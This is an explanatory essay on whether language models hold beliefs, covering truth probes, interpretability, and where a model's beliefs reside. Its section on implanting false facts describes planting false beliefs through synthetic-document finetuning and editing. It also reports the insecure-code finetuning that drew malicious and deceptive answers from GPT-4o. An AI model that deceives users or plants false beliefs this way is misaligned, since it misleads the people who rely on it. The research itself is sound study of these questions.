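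Coherence is also different from similarity to people. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 25 to 30 people on each of 210 everyday inferences whose conclusions were likely or unlikely rather than certain. People's answers were graded and varied, and none of eight reasoning models reproduced their spread. This difference matters to a psychofunctionalist who includes the human pattern of judgement in the role of belief, but an interpretationist can ignore it, since an agent may be rational without judging as people do.

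### Who should be persuaded

For an interpretationist, Smolin and Wilder's experiment is close to a direct test of whether a model has beliefs. It supports attributing degrees of belief to the most capable models, at least about yes-or-no questions that they can answer in one reply. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether the method would work as well for longer tasks.

The evidence also bears on two of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*. One is that a model should give the same answer whenever someone asks. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, though models with extra training on a narrow task often do. The other is that a model shouldn't change its answer without new evidence. Pal and colleagues told models that an answer was wrong and checked whether they were more likely to keep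 answers they were more confident in. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44, so the doctor's question, "Are you sure?", would have been a fair test of either model.

A structuralist needs to concede little, as a simple risk calculator shows. Suppose a program turns a patient's details into a probability of kidney disease and recommends screening whenever the result exceeds a threshold a clerk typed in. On the kidney cases it would be more coherent than any language model. Its β would be enormous, and its stated probability would predict every decision. An interpretationist can deny that the program and the thermostat have beliefs, because there is a short explanation of how each works, whereas nobody has a comparably short explanation of how a language model handles patients, werewolves and surveys. But Block's lookup-table machine could be as versatile as a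 language model if the people who filled in its table had been consistent.

Yamin and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own tests. A model that passes them behaves like some nearly rational agent who holds the belief it reports, but they describe this result as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it. A sophisticated enough deceiver could also pass. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the model has beliefs. They also warn that a model may form its beliefs and respond to evidence by mechanisms quite unlike ours, and for a structuralist the dispute is about whether it does.

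## What has been found inside language models

Researchers have also looked inside the network, because behaviour alone can't show what produced it. For the clinic agent, this would mean recording the model's activations while it reads its notes and looking for a representation of twelve vials. Finding one would not be enough to show a belief, because the model would also represent twelve vials if the nurse had only written that she hoped for twelve. A belief would have to be a state that marks the statement that there are twelve vials as true and affects what the model does next.

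In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) call this an internal representation of truth. The model would tag a sentence as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, and combine the tag with other information to work out what to write. They don't claim that every believer needs such tags, since people successfully attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone could look inside a brain. But the usual ways of measuring belief work badly on a model. Economists can measure people's beliefs by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can read every number in a network, change any of them, and start again from the same state, which nobody can do with the nurse.

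Smolin and Wilder's later results suggest that behaviour reveals more than Herrmann and Levinstein expected, but there is still a practical reason to look inside models. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, we deal with people by attributing mental states to them and intervening on those states, and some researchers hope to do the same with models by finding the representations that make up their beliefs, desires and intentions.

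### How a truth probe works

The main tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer the activation for a token is a long list of numbers. To build a truth probe, researchers proceed as follows:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false.
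2. They run each statement through the model and save the activation for its last token at a chosen layer.
3. They adjust the probe until it separates the activations of the true statements from those of the false ones.
4. They test it on statements that it has not yet processed, preferably about other subjects.

The probe receives only the activations, not the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein compare its task to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about.

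A common kind of probe multiplies each number in the activation by its own constant, adds the results and one further constant, and converts the total into a probability. Suppose an activation consists of just two numbers, 2 and 1, and the probe multiplies them by 1.5 and −0.5. If the further constant is −0.5, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻²) turns this into a probability of 0.88 that the statement is true.

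In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on their own test statements, which included simple claims such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none containing "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. It stayed low even after they trained the probes on other negated statements, so the probes had not learned to detect truth in general.

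This is hard to avoid, because researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes. Such statements tend to share other properties, such as being easy to check online or being accepted by most people in the West. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would score just as well. It would mislead us only on disputed questions, the ones we most want to ask about.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without known answers by looking for a pattern in the activations that behaved coherently. For instance, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to about 1. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd, so one can check for coherence without knowing the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile too. What most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent, so coherence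 can't distinguish it from the truth.

Even when a probe finds the right property, the model may never use it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the network might have stored only the list of moves. A powerful enough probe could have learned the rules during its own training and worked out the board from that list, in which case only the probe would represent the board.

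### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a state in a model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the tags should mostly be correct on questions we would expect the model to get right. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain much. Davidson's interpreter makes a similar assumption about a speaker, though only on plain matters such as whether it is raining.

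For coherence, "twelve vials remain" and "it is not the case that twelve vials remain" should get opposite tags, while "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same tag. The method of reading the tags should also work for combinations of sentences, such as "twelve vials remain and the clinic is open".

Uniformity means that the same method works for vials, cities and arithmetic. Without it, researchers could not read the model's view of a subject on which they had not trained the probe. The evidence is weakly against uniformity. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false could differ even between statements about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement, and allow that a model that tracked truth differently for different subjects would still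 have beliefs in some sense. This seems right, since people may not store all their beliefs in one place or in one way either.

The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the tags when generating text. Researchers test this by changing the tags. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises someone going out in the rain with a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. The researchers then alter the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to resemble that of a false statement. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the tag.

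An invented case shows why the first three standards aren't enough. Suppose two simple networks answer questions about the clinic, and each reduces any statement to two numbers, *t* and *s*. *t* is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. *s* is 1 if the statement repeats the wording of an earlier message and −1 if it doesn't. Each network computes a score and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Network A's score is 3*t* and network B's is 3*s*.

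A probe that reads *t* is always right in both networks and on every subject, and its reading changes sign when someone adds "not" to a statement. The researchers then change *t* from 1 to −1 for the statement "twelve vials remain", which is true and repeats the nurse's wording.

| Network | Score and answer before the change | Score and answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, "yes" | −3, "no" |
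| B | 3, "yes" | 3, "yes" |

In network B, *t* meets the first three standards and fails the fourth. If the doctor asks whether a dozen vials are left, *t* is 1 but *s* is −1, so B answers "no", despite containing a perfect record of the truth. It would be odd to say that B believes there are a dozen vials.

Testing whether a real model uses a truth tag is harder, because nobody knows in enough detail how the model turns its beliefs into text. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would write different things. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true and checked whether altering the supposed truth tag changed its answer. That tests only one use of the tag, and a belief should have many uses. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how tags should change over time. This is a large omission for a functionalist, because the tag on "twelve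 vials remain" ought to change if the nurse corrects her count to two.

### Goldstein and Levinstein on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's activations represent the world at all, which is a broader question than whether they tag statements as true. They take five conditions from the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all five.

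One condition is that internal states carry information about the world, which the Othello probes support. Another is that these states cause the system's behaviour. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the network's activations so that a square represented as one colour was represented as the other. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. This is good evidence that the network itself represented the board, rather than the probe having computed it from other information in the activations.

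Researchers have also traced longer causal chains in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When it writes verse, internal features for a rhyming word become active before it writes the line leading up to that word. Many of the same features are active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. The model also answers some factual questions by combining facts it has stored separately. This is particularly relevant to belief, because a belief is supposed to lead to new conclusions when combined with other beliefs.

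Goldstein and Levinstein's next condition is that representations interact in ways familiar from everyday psychology. Some of the best evidence for this comes from networks trained on sequences of symbols generated by a process with hidden states. For example, a machine might have three settings and print certain letters more often in each. Someone who sees only the letters can keep updating her probabilities for the three settings. Adam Shai and colleagues found in 2024 that networks trained on such sequences arranged their activations in the geometric pattern that these probabilities would form, even when the pattern was a complicated fractal. The activations also carried information about the future beyond the next symbol. Such representations are closer to credences than a true-or-false tag is, though the sequences were artificial.

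According to structural theories of representation, a representation must mirror the structure of what it represents, as a map mirrors the layout of a town. These theories are unrelated to structuralism about belief, because they compare a system's states with the world, not with a human brain. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, grids of 0s containing a single 1. After examples covering only northerly and easterly directions, it could also name southerly and westerly ones. After examples that paired names of reds with numerical colour codes, it could predict codes for blues. Its concepts seemed to stand in the right relations to one another, so that once it had connected some of them to the grid or the codes, it could connect the rest.

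The remaining condition, which is close to Millikan's, is that a process like natural selection shaped the states to represent what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training qualifies. They argue that it doesn't matter that mutations are random while training changes the weights in a direction chosen to reduce error, because either process makes it meaningful to say that a state is working properly or going wrong. Their argument doesn't resolve Butlin's doubt about what training selects for.

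Goldstein and Levinstein also report contrary results. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that models could do well on standard tests even when their internal models of a domain, such as the map of a city, were incoherent to varying degrees. Some models can complete "A is B" but not "B is A". A person who learns that the head nurse is Ana can also say that Ana is the head nurse, so this failure suggests that the model has stored something narrower than a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may exist but depend heavily on context. They consider the evidence for representation quite strong, but think belief also requires robust dispositions to act, and leave open whether models have these.

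### From concepts to whole thoughts

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, in a 2026 framework that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, distinguish having a concept from keeping track of a fact. A model could have a concept of a vial without keeping track of how many remain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most research on models has been better at finding concepts than at finding which facts a model keeps track of. Even if we knew that the concepts of ordering and vaccine were active in the clinic agent, we would not know whether it was representing "order vaccine" or "don't order vaccine". And if we knew it was representing a vaccine shortage, we would still need to know whether it took the shortage to be real, was supposing it for the sake of argument, or wanted it to happen.

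He calls the attempt to find out such things propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For the clinic agent, part of the log might be:

- **Judgement (credence 0.95):** Twelve vials remain.
- **Goal:** The clinic has enough vaccine this week.
- **Judgement (credence 0.9):** Twelve vials will last the week.
- **Action:** Order nothing.

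Chalmers expects this to take decades, and he finds serious limits in each current method. One method, causal tracing, finds the part of a network on which a particular answer depends. Researchers ask a model where the Eiffel Tower is, scramble the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. They have used this method to edit the model so that it places the tower in Rome. The edited model's advice to people who want to see the tower is to fly to Rome. But it doesn't complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", whereas someone who really believed that the tower was in Rome presumably would.

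Probes usually need a separate training run for each proposition, and researchers must know the truth in advance. Probes also reveal more about belief-like states than about goals. Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly overcame the need for separate training runs by training probes for names and for countries, and another to detect which name went with which country. With these probes, they could read off a whole proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

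A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each nonzero number will correspond to something we can recognise. The largest one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with only about a hundred active at a time. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. The method can find concepts that nobody was looking for, but most of what it finds is concepts rather than propositions.

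A model's written reasoning does consist of propositions, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete record of the process that produced the answer.

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss a newer method, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues described in 2026. Karvonen's team trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. With such an "activation oracle", the doctor could in principle ask how many vials there are according to the clinic agent. No one would have to build a new probe for each question, but the oracle might infer the answer from information in the activations that the agent doesn't use, just as a complex probe could infer the Othello board. To check, an experimenter would still have to change the agent's activations and see whether its orders changed.

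In the Conference on Philosophy of AI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon argue that it may be premature to accept that language models have the internal representations that representationalists require for belief, or something close to them. Their reason is that neither probes nor interventions have uncovered representations of the relevant kind in state-of-the-art models.

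Some of the evidence already described is open to this objection. The network with the clearest internal board was trained only on Othello, and the tidiest pattern of probabilities appeared in networks trained on artificial sequences. The features found in commercial models often stand for concepts, and representing a concept is not the same as having a belief. The studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku come closer, because they show stored facts combining to produce an answer, but they don't show one state that affects a model's answers, plans and actions the way the nurse's belief affects hers. Curtis-Trudel and Lennon regard their argument as a guide for further research, so they don't claim that such a state could never be found.

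### Implanting false facts

A capable model's beliefs, if it has any, will mostly be true, which makes it hard to tell whether a probe is reading what the model believes or simply what is true. One solution is to give the model a false belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and measured how far each came to behave like something the model had learned in its original training. They call this "belief depth". They chose facts of four kinds:

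| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| An event the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| An egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

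For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences. They then tried three ways of implanting it:

- **Prompting.** Another model wrote twenty persuasive sets of instructions that presented the fact as true, and the researchers used the most effective one. The weights of the model did not change.
- **Mechanistic editing.** They broke the description into single claims and used a technique called AlphaEdit to alter the weights most closely connected with each claim.
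- **Synthetic document finetuning.** They generated 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained the model further on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the ordinary pages and a marker at the start of each invented document, the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

#### Whether the model used the fact

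To measure generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the model tasks to which the fact was relevant but which didn't mention it. One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. A model that only repeated the sentence about cakes would not allow for extra wear from the higher temperature when estimating maintenance. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

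Mechanistic editing did badly on these tests. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both worked well, though they did less well on practical tasks involving egregious facts. Some facts also changed a model's answers on distantly related topics. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

The results for events after the training data ended are less impressive than they look. The researchers chose surprising real events and implanted the claim that these events hadn't happened, but the unedited model already tended to treat that claim as plausible.

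#### Whether the fact survived a challenge

Prompting did much worse on the tests of robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model then affirmed facts implanted by prompting much less often, but those from synthetic documents only slightly less often. They also asked the model to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four rounds. Models trained on synthetic documents usually missed the error and held their position in the debate, often trying to persuade the other model. The exceptions were mainly the egregious facts.

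Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, using six of the facts and up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case it wrote that the common advice for cakes was 350°F, compared that with 450°F and settled on 450°F. Models rarely reversed a conclusion they had reached early in their reasoning.

Some of this stubbornness may not count in favour of belief. On most accounts, a belief should respond to evidence, and the opponent in the debate pointed out real contradictions. A person who never gave way to such arguments would still have a belief, but a dogmatic one. The instruction to answer from first principles is a better test, because it contains no new evidence about cakes. If a prompted model abandons the fact when merely asked to be sincere, it was probably just following its instructions.

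This result doesn't necessarily mean that the clinic agent's belief about the count would be shallow, even though the agent also gets the count from text in its context window. The prompts in the experiment mostly contradicted something the model had learned in training, and the nurse's message doesn't. A fairer test would tell the agent something true and unsurprising about the refrigerator, then ask it what it really thinks.

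#### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. After prompting or training on synthetic documents, the probe usually classified the false statement as true and the true one as false, again except for the most egregious facts. So an accurate truth probe does not simply detect what is true, since it tends to be wrong where the model is wrong.

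In a harder test, they implanted twenty false facts and twenty true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added twenty facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It failed on the most plausible facts from synthetic documents, including all the events after the training data ended and three of the five earlier events. Subtle falsehoods, such as the one about concrete, could therefore survive questioning and still leave a detectable difference in the activations.

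Slocum and colleagues warn that a difference of this kind need not mean disbelief. They found that the probe used features connected with hypothetical situations and with how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been detecting that. A person might also remember a fact from a sensational magazine differently from one she learned at school, and believe both.

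The false law of gravity remained shallow in another way. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. Schwitzgebel would probably call this an in-between case of believing*. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum might compare it to Lewis's contradictory beliefs about the streets of Princeton, which lasted because he never brought them together.

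### The role of belief and human mechanisms

These findings could support the conclusion that a model has states with the functional role of belief, and the separate conclusion that the mechanisms producing those states resemble ours. A functionalist with a coarse account of that role needs only the first conclusion to say that the model has beliefs, while a structuralist also needs the second.

A probe's accuracy is weak evidence for either conclusion, since even network B contained a perfect record of the truth. Interventions give functionalists better evidence, because they show that a state affects what the model does. The tests with synthetic documents show effects across a wider range of tasks. One implanted fact changed the model's software, safety advice and estimates, though nobody had written these into the training documents as separate answers. Block's lookup table lacks this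 kind of unity. But Slocum and colleagues measure depth by comparing implanted facts with the model's ordinary knowledge, so someone who denies that the model believes that Paris is in France can accept every result and say that the implanted facts have become equally good imitations of belief.

There is much less evidence of human-like mechanisms. Some of it comes from a study of GPT-4 by Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe. When people decide whether something is a mop, they care about why someone made it, but they care more about its physical form and what a user does with it. GPT-4's judgements showed a similar pattern, which might mean it relied on a similar causal model of objects. Musker and Pavlick hesitate to conclude this because they looked only at its answers.

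Researchers who have examined networks in detail have sometimes found methods quite unlike ours. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock. It first memorised examples, but later it placed the numbers on a circle and computed the sum using a method from the mathematics of waves. Some researchers think that the Othello network chooses moves by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Either network could still have representations that strongly influence what it does. A structuralist would want to know whether such differences matter for belief.

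Experiments with synthetic documents also suggest that beliefs form differently in models than in people. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to implant a single false fact in a model, whereas a person can be firmly convinced of something after hearing it once from a friend. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the false fact had to override what the model had already learned, and a model can also take in a new fact from a single message. Still, a model learns in conversation and through changes to its weights by separate processes, and a structuralist could reasonably ask whether human memory has a similar division.

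Chalmers thinks we don't need an answer. He shares Block's worry about excluding Martians, and he doubts that our word "belief" is tied to the details of human psychology. If it is, we can define "generalized propositional attitudes" that don't depend on those details and look for them instead. Very simple systems could have these, since he thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal. A structuralist could therefore accept a complete thought log for the clinic agent and still deny that any line of it recorded a belief.

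To support that denial, though, she would need to compare the agent's mechanisms with the nurse's. The research on probes and implanted facts compares models only with the world or with themselves, and nobody can yet read the nurse's belief about the vials from her brain, change it directly, and see what happens to her other thoughts. For now, the structuralist knows a good deal about how differently the two systems are built, but much less about whether they differ in how they hold a belief.

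## Whether the believer is the model, the conversation or the character

The nurse's belief about the vials belongs to the nurse, but if the clinic's AI system also contains a belief about them, it is harder to say what that belief belongs to. The system includes a model with fixed weights, the conversations the model takes part in, the character it plays in them, and a file of notes. These can be inconsistent with one another about the stock.

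Suppose two conversations with the same model are open at noon. In one, the nurse has just reported that twelve vials remain. In the other, a colleague has reported that she dropped ten of them and two remain. The notes still list yesterday's count of fifteen. If the doctor asked for the count, she would get "twelve" in the first conversation and "two" in the second. By evening, the notes list two vials and both conversations are over.

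| Possible believer | What it is | Its count at noon | Its count overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The function that the network's design and trained weights define | None | None |
| Physical instance | One machine running the model | Depends on which conversations it is processing | None |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines | Twelve in one, two in the other | None, once the conversation has ended |
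| Character | The helpful stock-keeper that the model plays | Twelve in one conversation, two in the other | None, while nothing is playing it |
| Whole agent | The model together with its notes, instructions and tools | Fifteen in the notes, twelve and two in the conversations | Two |

Developers of real agents face the same choice when they write instructions. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, quotes a file included in the agents' prompts: "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory." The first half fits the view that the believer lasts for one conversation, and the second fits the view that it lasts as long as its notes.

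### The conversation as believer

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people are talking to a virtual entity tied to a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. He attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to this entity, which leaves open whether it has real beliefs.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons. The model is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation, so its belief can't change from twelve to two when somebody drops the vials. Its behaviour also varies too much between conversations for any one set of beliefs to fit. A machine does change, but successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once. If the machine were the believer, the doctor might talk to three believers in one conversation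 and share each of them with other users.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts Chalmers's comparison of LLM interlocutors to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Machines around the world run the cart, yet it is a real thing that keeps what you put in it. So something can be spread over many machines and still be one thing. This doesn't settle whether it has beliefs, since nobody thinks the shopping cart does.

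Some systems switch models mid-conversation, for instance to pass a hard question to a model that reasons for longer. Chalmers therefore identifies the believer with what he calls a thread, a sequence of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before.

Jonathan Birch thinks that even this much persistence is an illusion. He argues that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of the model's processing to the next, which is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that there are many more connections, because the model saves some of its internal results as it processes each token and uses them in later steps. When Llama 3 70B is processing its 101st token, it has 64,000 such links to its earlier processing, each carrying 128 numbers.

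What the links carry matters more than how many there are. When Claude planned a rhyme for "grab it", the links carried the word "rabbit" forward until the line was finished. If a different model had taken over after the words "His hunger", it would have received those words without the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". If the same model had moved to another server, it would have reprocessed the transcript and rebuilt practically the same internal states. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the mind changes when the model does, but not when only the server does, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

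This affects the agent's unwritten plans more than its count. The nurse's message is in the transcript, so any competent model that took over would also answer "twelve". Someone who thinks a belief is a particular internal state will say the new model has formed its own belief with the same content, while someone who cares only about what the state does may see no reason to count two beliefs.

In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) complains that Chalmers concentrates on mechanics and leaves out what experience is like. The complaint bears on belief only if belief requires consciousness, but then it matters a great deal. Birch thinks the only plausible candidates for consciousness are the physical machine and a single forward pass, which is one run of the network and produces one token. A believer that lasted for one token could not keep the count until the doctor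 asked for it.

### Dividing the system to predict it

Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar view from interpretationism. If a system believes whatever best predicts its behaviour, then the believers are the parts of the system whose behaviour we can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to them. The attributed states should be coherent and fairly simple, and we shouldn't divide the system into more parts than we need.

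The model as a whole does badly by this standard, because no single belief about the count predicts both "twelve" and "two". Instances do better. Beckmann and Butlin report Goldstein and Lederman's proposal that an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants whatever its prompt tells it to pursue. In the clinic, the prompted goal is to keep up the supply of vaccine. From that goal and the nurse's message, the doctor can predict that the first conversation will order nothing.

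But she can't use that conversation to predict tomorrow's order. She needs the notes for that. So once a system has a lasting memory, the same standard that favours the conversation over the model favours the whole agent over the conversation. It may sometimes favour smaller units too. In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, one model reached different degrees of belief in separate runs of reasoning about the same case. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* suggests measuring such differences to decide when to treat the runs as separate believers.

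### The character as believer

The character can also change partway through a conversation. Chalmers describes emails from people who say that a conscious being, which he calls "Aura", emerged during their long exchanges with a chatbot. Christina Lu and colleagues produced something similar by gradually steering a conversation towards the model's own experience, until the model claimed to be conscious.

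Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a character that is stable enough to recognise again, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes how researchers have looked for the mechanisms behind personas. They get a model to behave in contrasting ways, compare its activations, and take the difference as a direction, which they call a persona vector. Pushing the activations along this direction strengthens the corresponding trait, and pushing them the other way weakens it.

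Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the roles, though it took eight and nineteen in the other two models. In all three, the direction that accounted for the most variation separated roles such as teacher and librarian from roles such as ghost and demon.

Another experiment suggests that training can bring out some personas a model already has. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then sometimes gave malicious or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, whereas versions trained on secure code did not. Examples of insecure code could hardly have taught the model violent opinions, so Beckmann and Butlin think the training activated an "evil" persona that was already available.

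They also tested how a persona lasts through a conversation. In an Aura conversation with Qwen 3 32B, they altered the internal results saved from the model's earlier replies without changing the transcript. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. With the original saved results, every answer described the model as a "ghost in the machine". With the altered results, every answer described it as a "language model". So the model keeps up a character partly by using internal results saved from its earlier replies.

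Beckmann and Butlin draw two possible views from this. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation where one persona is active. On the model-persona view, it is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce that persona's behaviour in every conversation. They argue that both deserve to be taken as seriously as the virtual instance view, and they don't choose between the three. They regard the evidence as preliminary. The model-persona view in particular needs personas to have natural boundaries, and the evidence for that is only partial.

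Both views have awkward results for the stock count. If the first conversation drifts from the helpful stock-keeper to something like Aura, the new persona could still answer "twelve", because it has access to everything the old one learned. On the instance-persona view, the drift has created a new believer that already holds the old one's belief about the vials. It seems simpler to say that one believer has changed character. The railway worker Phineas Gage became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through his head, and friends said he was "no longer Gage", but it was still Gage who remembered his life before the accident. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a human body gives us a reason to count one person, and a conversation has no body.

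On the model-persona view, the helpful stock-keeper at noon is a single mind that believes both that twelve vials remain and that only two do. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. But someone who learns on Tuesday that the count has fallen gives up Monday's belief. The stock-keeper won't use what it learned in one conversation to correct its belief in the other unless it reads what it put in the notes during the first.

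Personas seem more useful for attributing desires than beliefs. Whether the system wants to keep the clinic supplied may well depend on which persona is active, but the number of vials it reports depends mostly on the messages it has received.

### Playing someone who believes

The philosophers above disagree about which part of the system believes. On another view, perhaps no part does, and the model only plays someone who believes. Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. In 2023 he and his colleagues proposed describing a chatbot as role-playing. The doctor can then say that the model plays a careful stock-keeper who thinks twelve vials remain, and can use that description to predict what the model will do. Shanahan and his colleagues offered this mainly as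 a safe way of talking, and made no strong claim about whether the model has mental states of its own.

Dung and Thormann (2026) point out that researchers use the vocabulary of role-play in many different and perhaps contradictory ways. For example, saying that the model plays a believer might mean that it has other beliefs, which it hides, or that it has no beliefs at all.

Shevlin's paper *Three frameworks for AI mentality* distinguishes three positions. On the "mindless machines" view, saying that the agent believes twelve vials remain is false and inappropriate. On the "mere roleplayers" view, it is false but useful, like saying that Hamlet suspects his uncle. On the view that language models are "minimal cognitive agents", some such statements are literally true, though the beliefs may differ from ours in several ways.

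Shevlin thinks role-play is a good account of a model's claims to have a body or feelings, but he objects that ordinary role-play needs a player. We can predict a character in a play because an actor or author with a real mind worked out what that character would do. If the model has no beliefs or intentions, something else has to explain why predictions about its character come true.

One answer is that the people who wrote the training text did the thinking. Shevlin compares this to a game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only the last few words, and a readable story emerges that nobody planned. He thinks the comparison suits models that have had only their initial training, which switch between voices. It fits less well with a system that keeps one character, takes in new information and uses tools. The writers of the training text didn't know about the dropped vials,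 so someone or something else has to connect them with the order for more.

Shevlin suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states, and how much feeling goes with it. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative but don't fit this into the rest of their picture of the world, so their state is like belief in only some respects. The agent's count combines well with other information and presumably involves no feeling. Shevlin adds that much of what models pick up in use lasts only for one context window or belongs to one user's account, so the choice of bearer also affects how belief-like a state is.

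### When the performance never stops

Playing a believer usually differs from believing because the performance has limits. An actress may say on stage that twelve vials remain, but if someone in the audience needed a vaccine, she wouldn't look in the prop refrigerator. Now suppose that she keeps up the performance in every circumstance. She gives the same count at home, uses it to decide how much real vaccine to order, and is astonished to find the refrigerator empty. If we still want to call this acting, we have to suppose that she privately thinks something else.

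The claim that a model is only playing a role is testable only if it means that either the model would drop the belief in some circumstances or it contains other states that contradict what it says. Researchers have looked for both. In the experiments on implanted facts, models often dropped a fact given only in the prompt, as if they had stopped playing a role, but mostly kept a fact they had been trained on.

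For the second possibility, Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Sturgeon and colleagues, which found that models' internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same when they convincingly played historical figures. A model might therefore play an ancient astronomer, write that the sun goes round the earth, and still represent this as false. The kind of training that produced the evil persona changed the representations of truth more broadly. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a direction in a model's internal representations that marks claims as true or false depended on the persona. So in some cases the model's opinion differs from that of the character it is playing, while in others the character's opinion may be the only one the model has.

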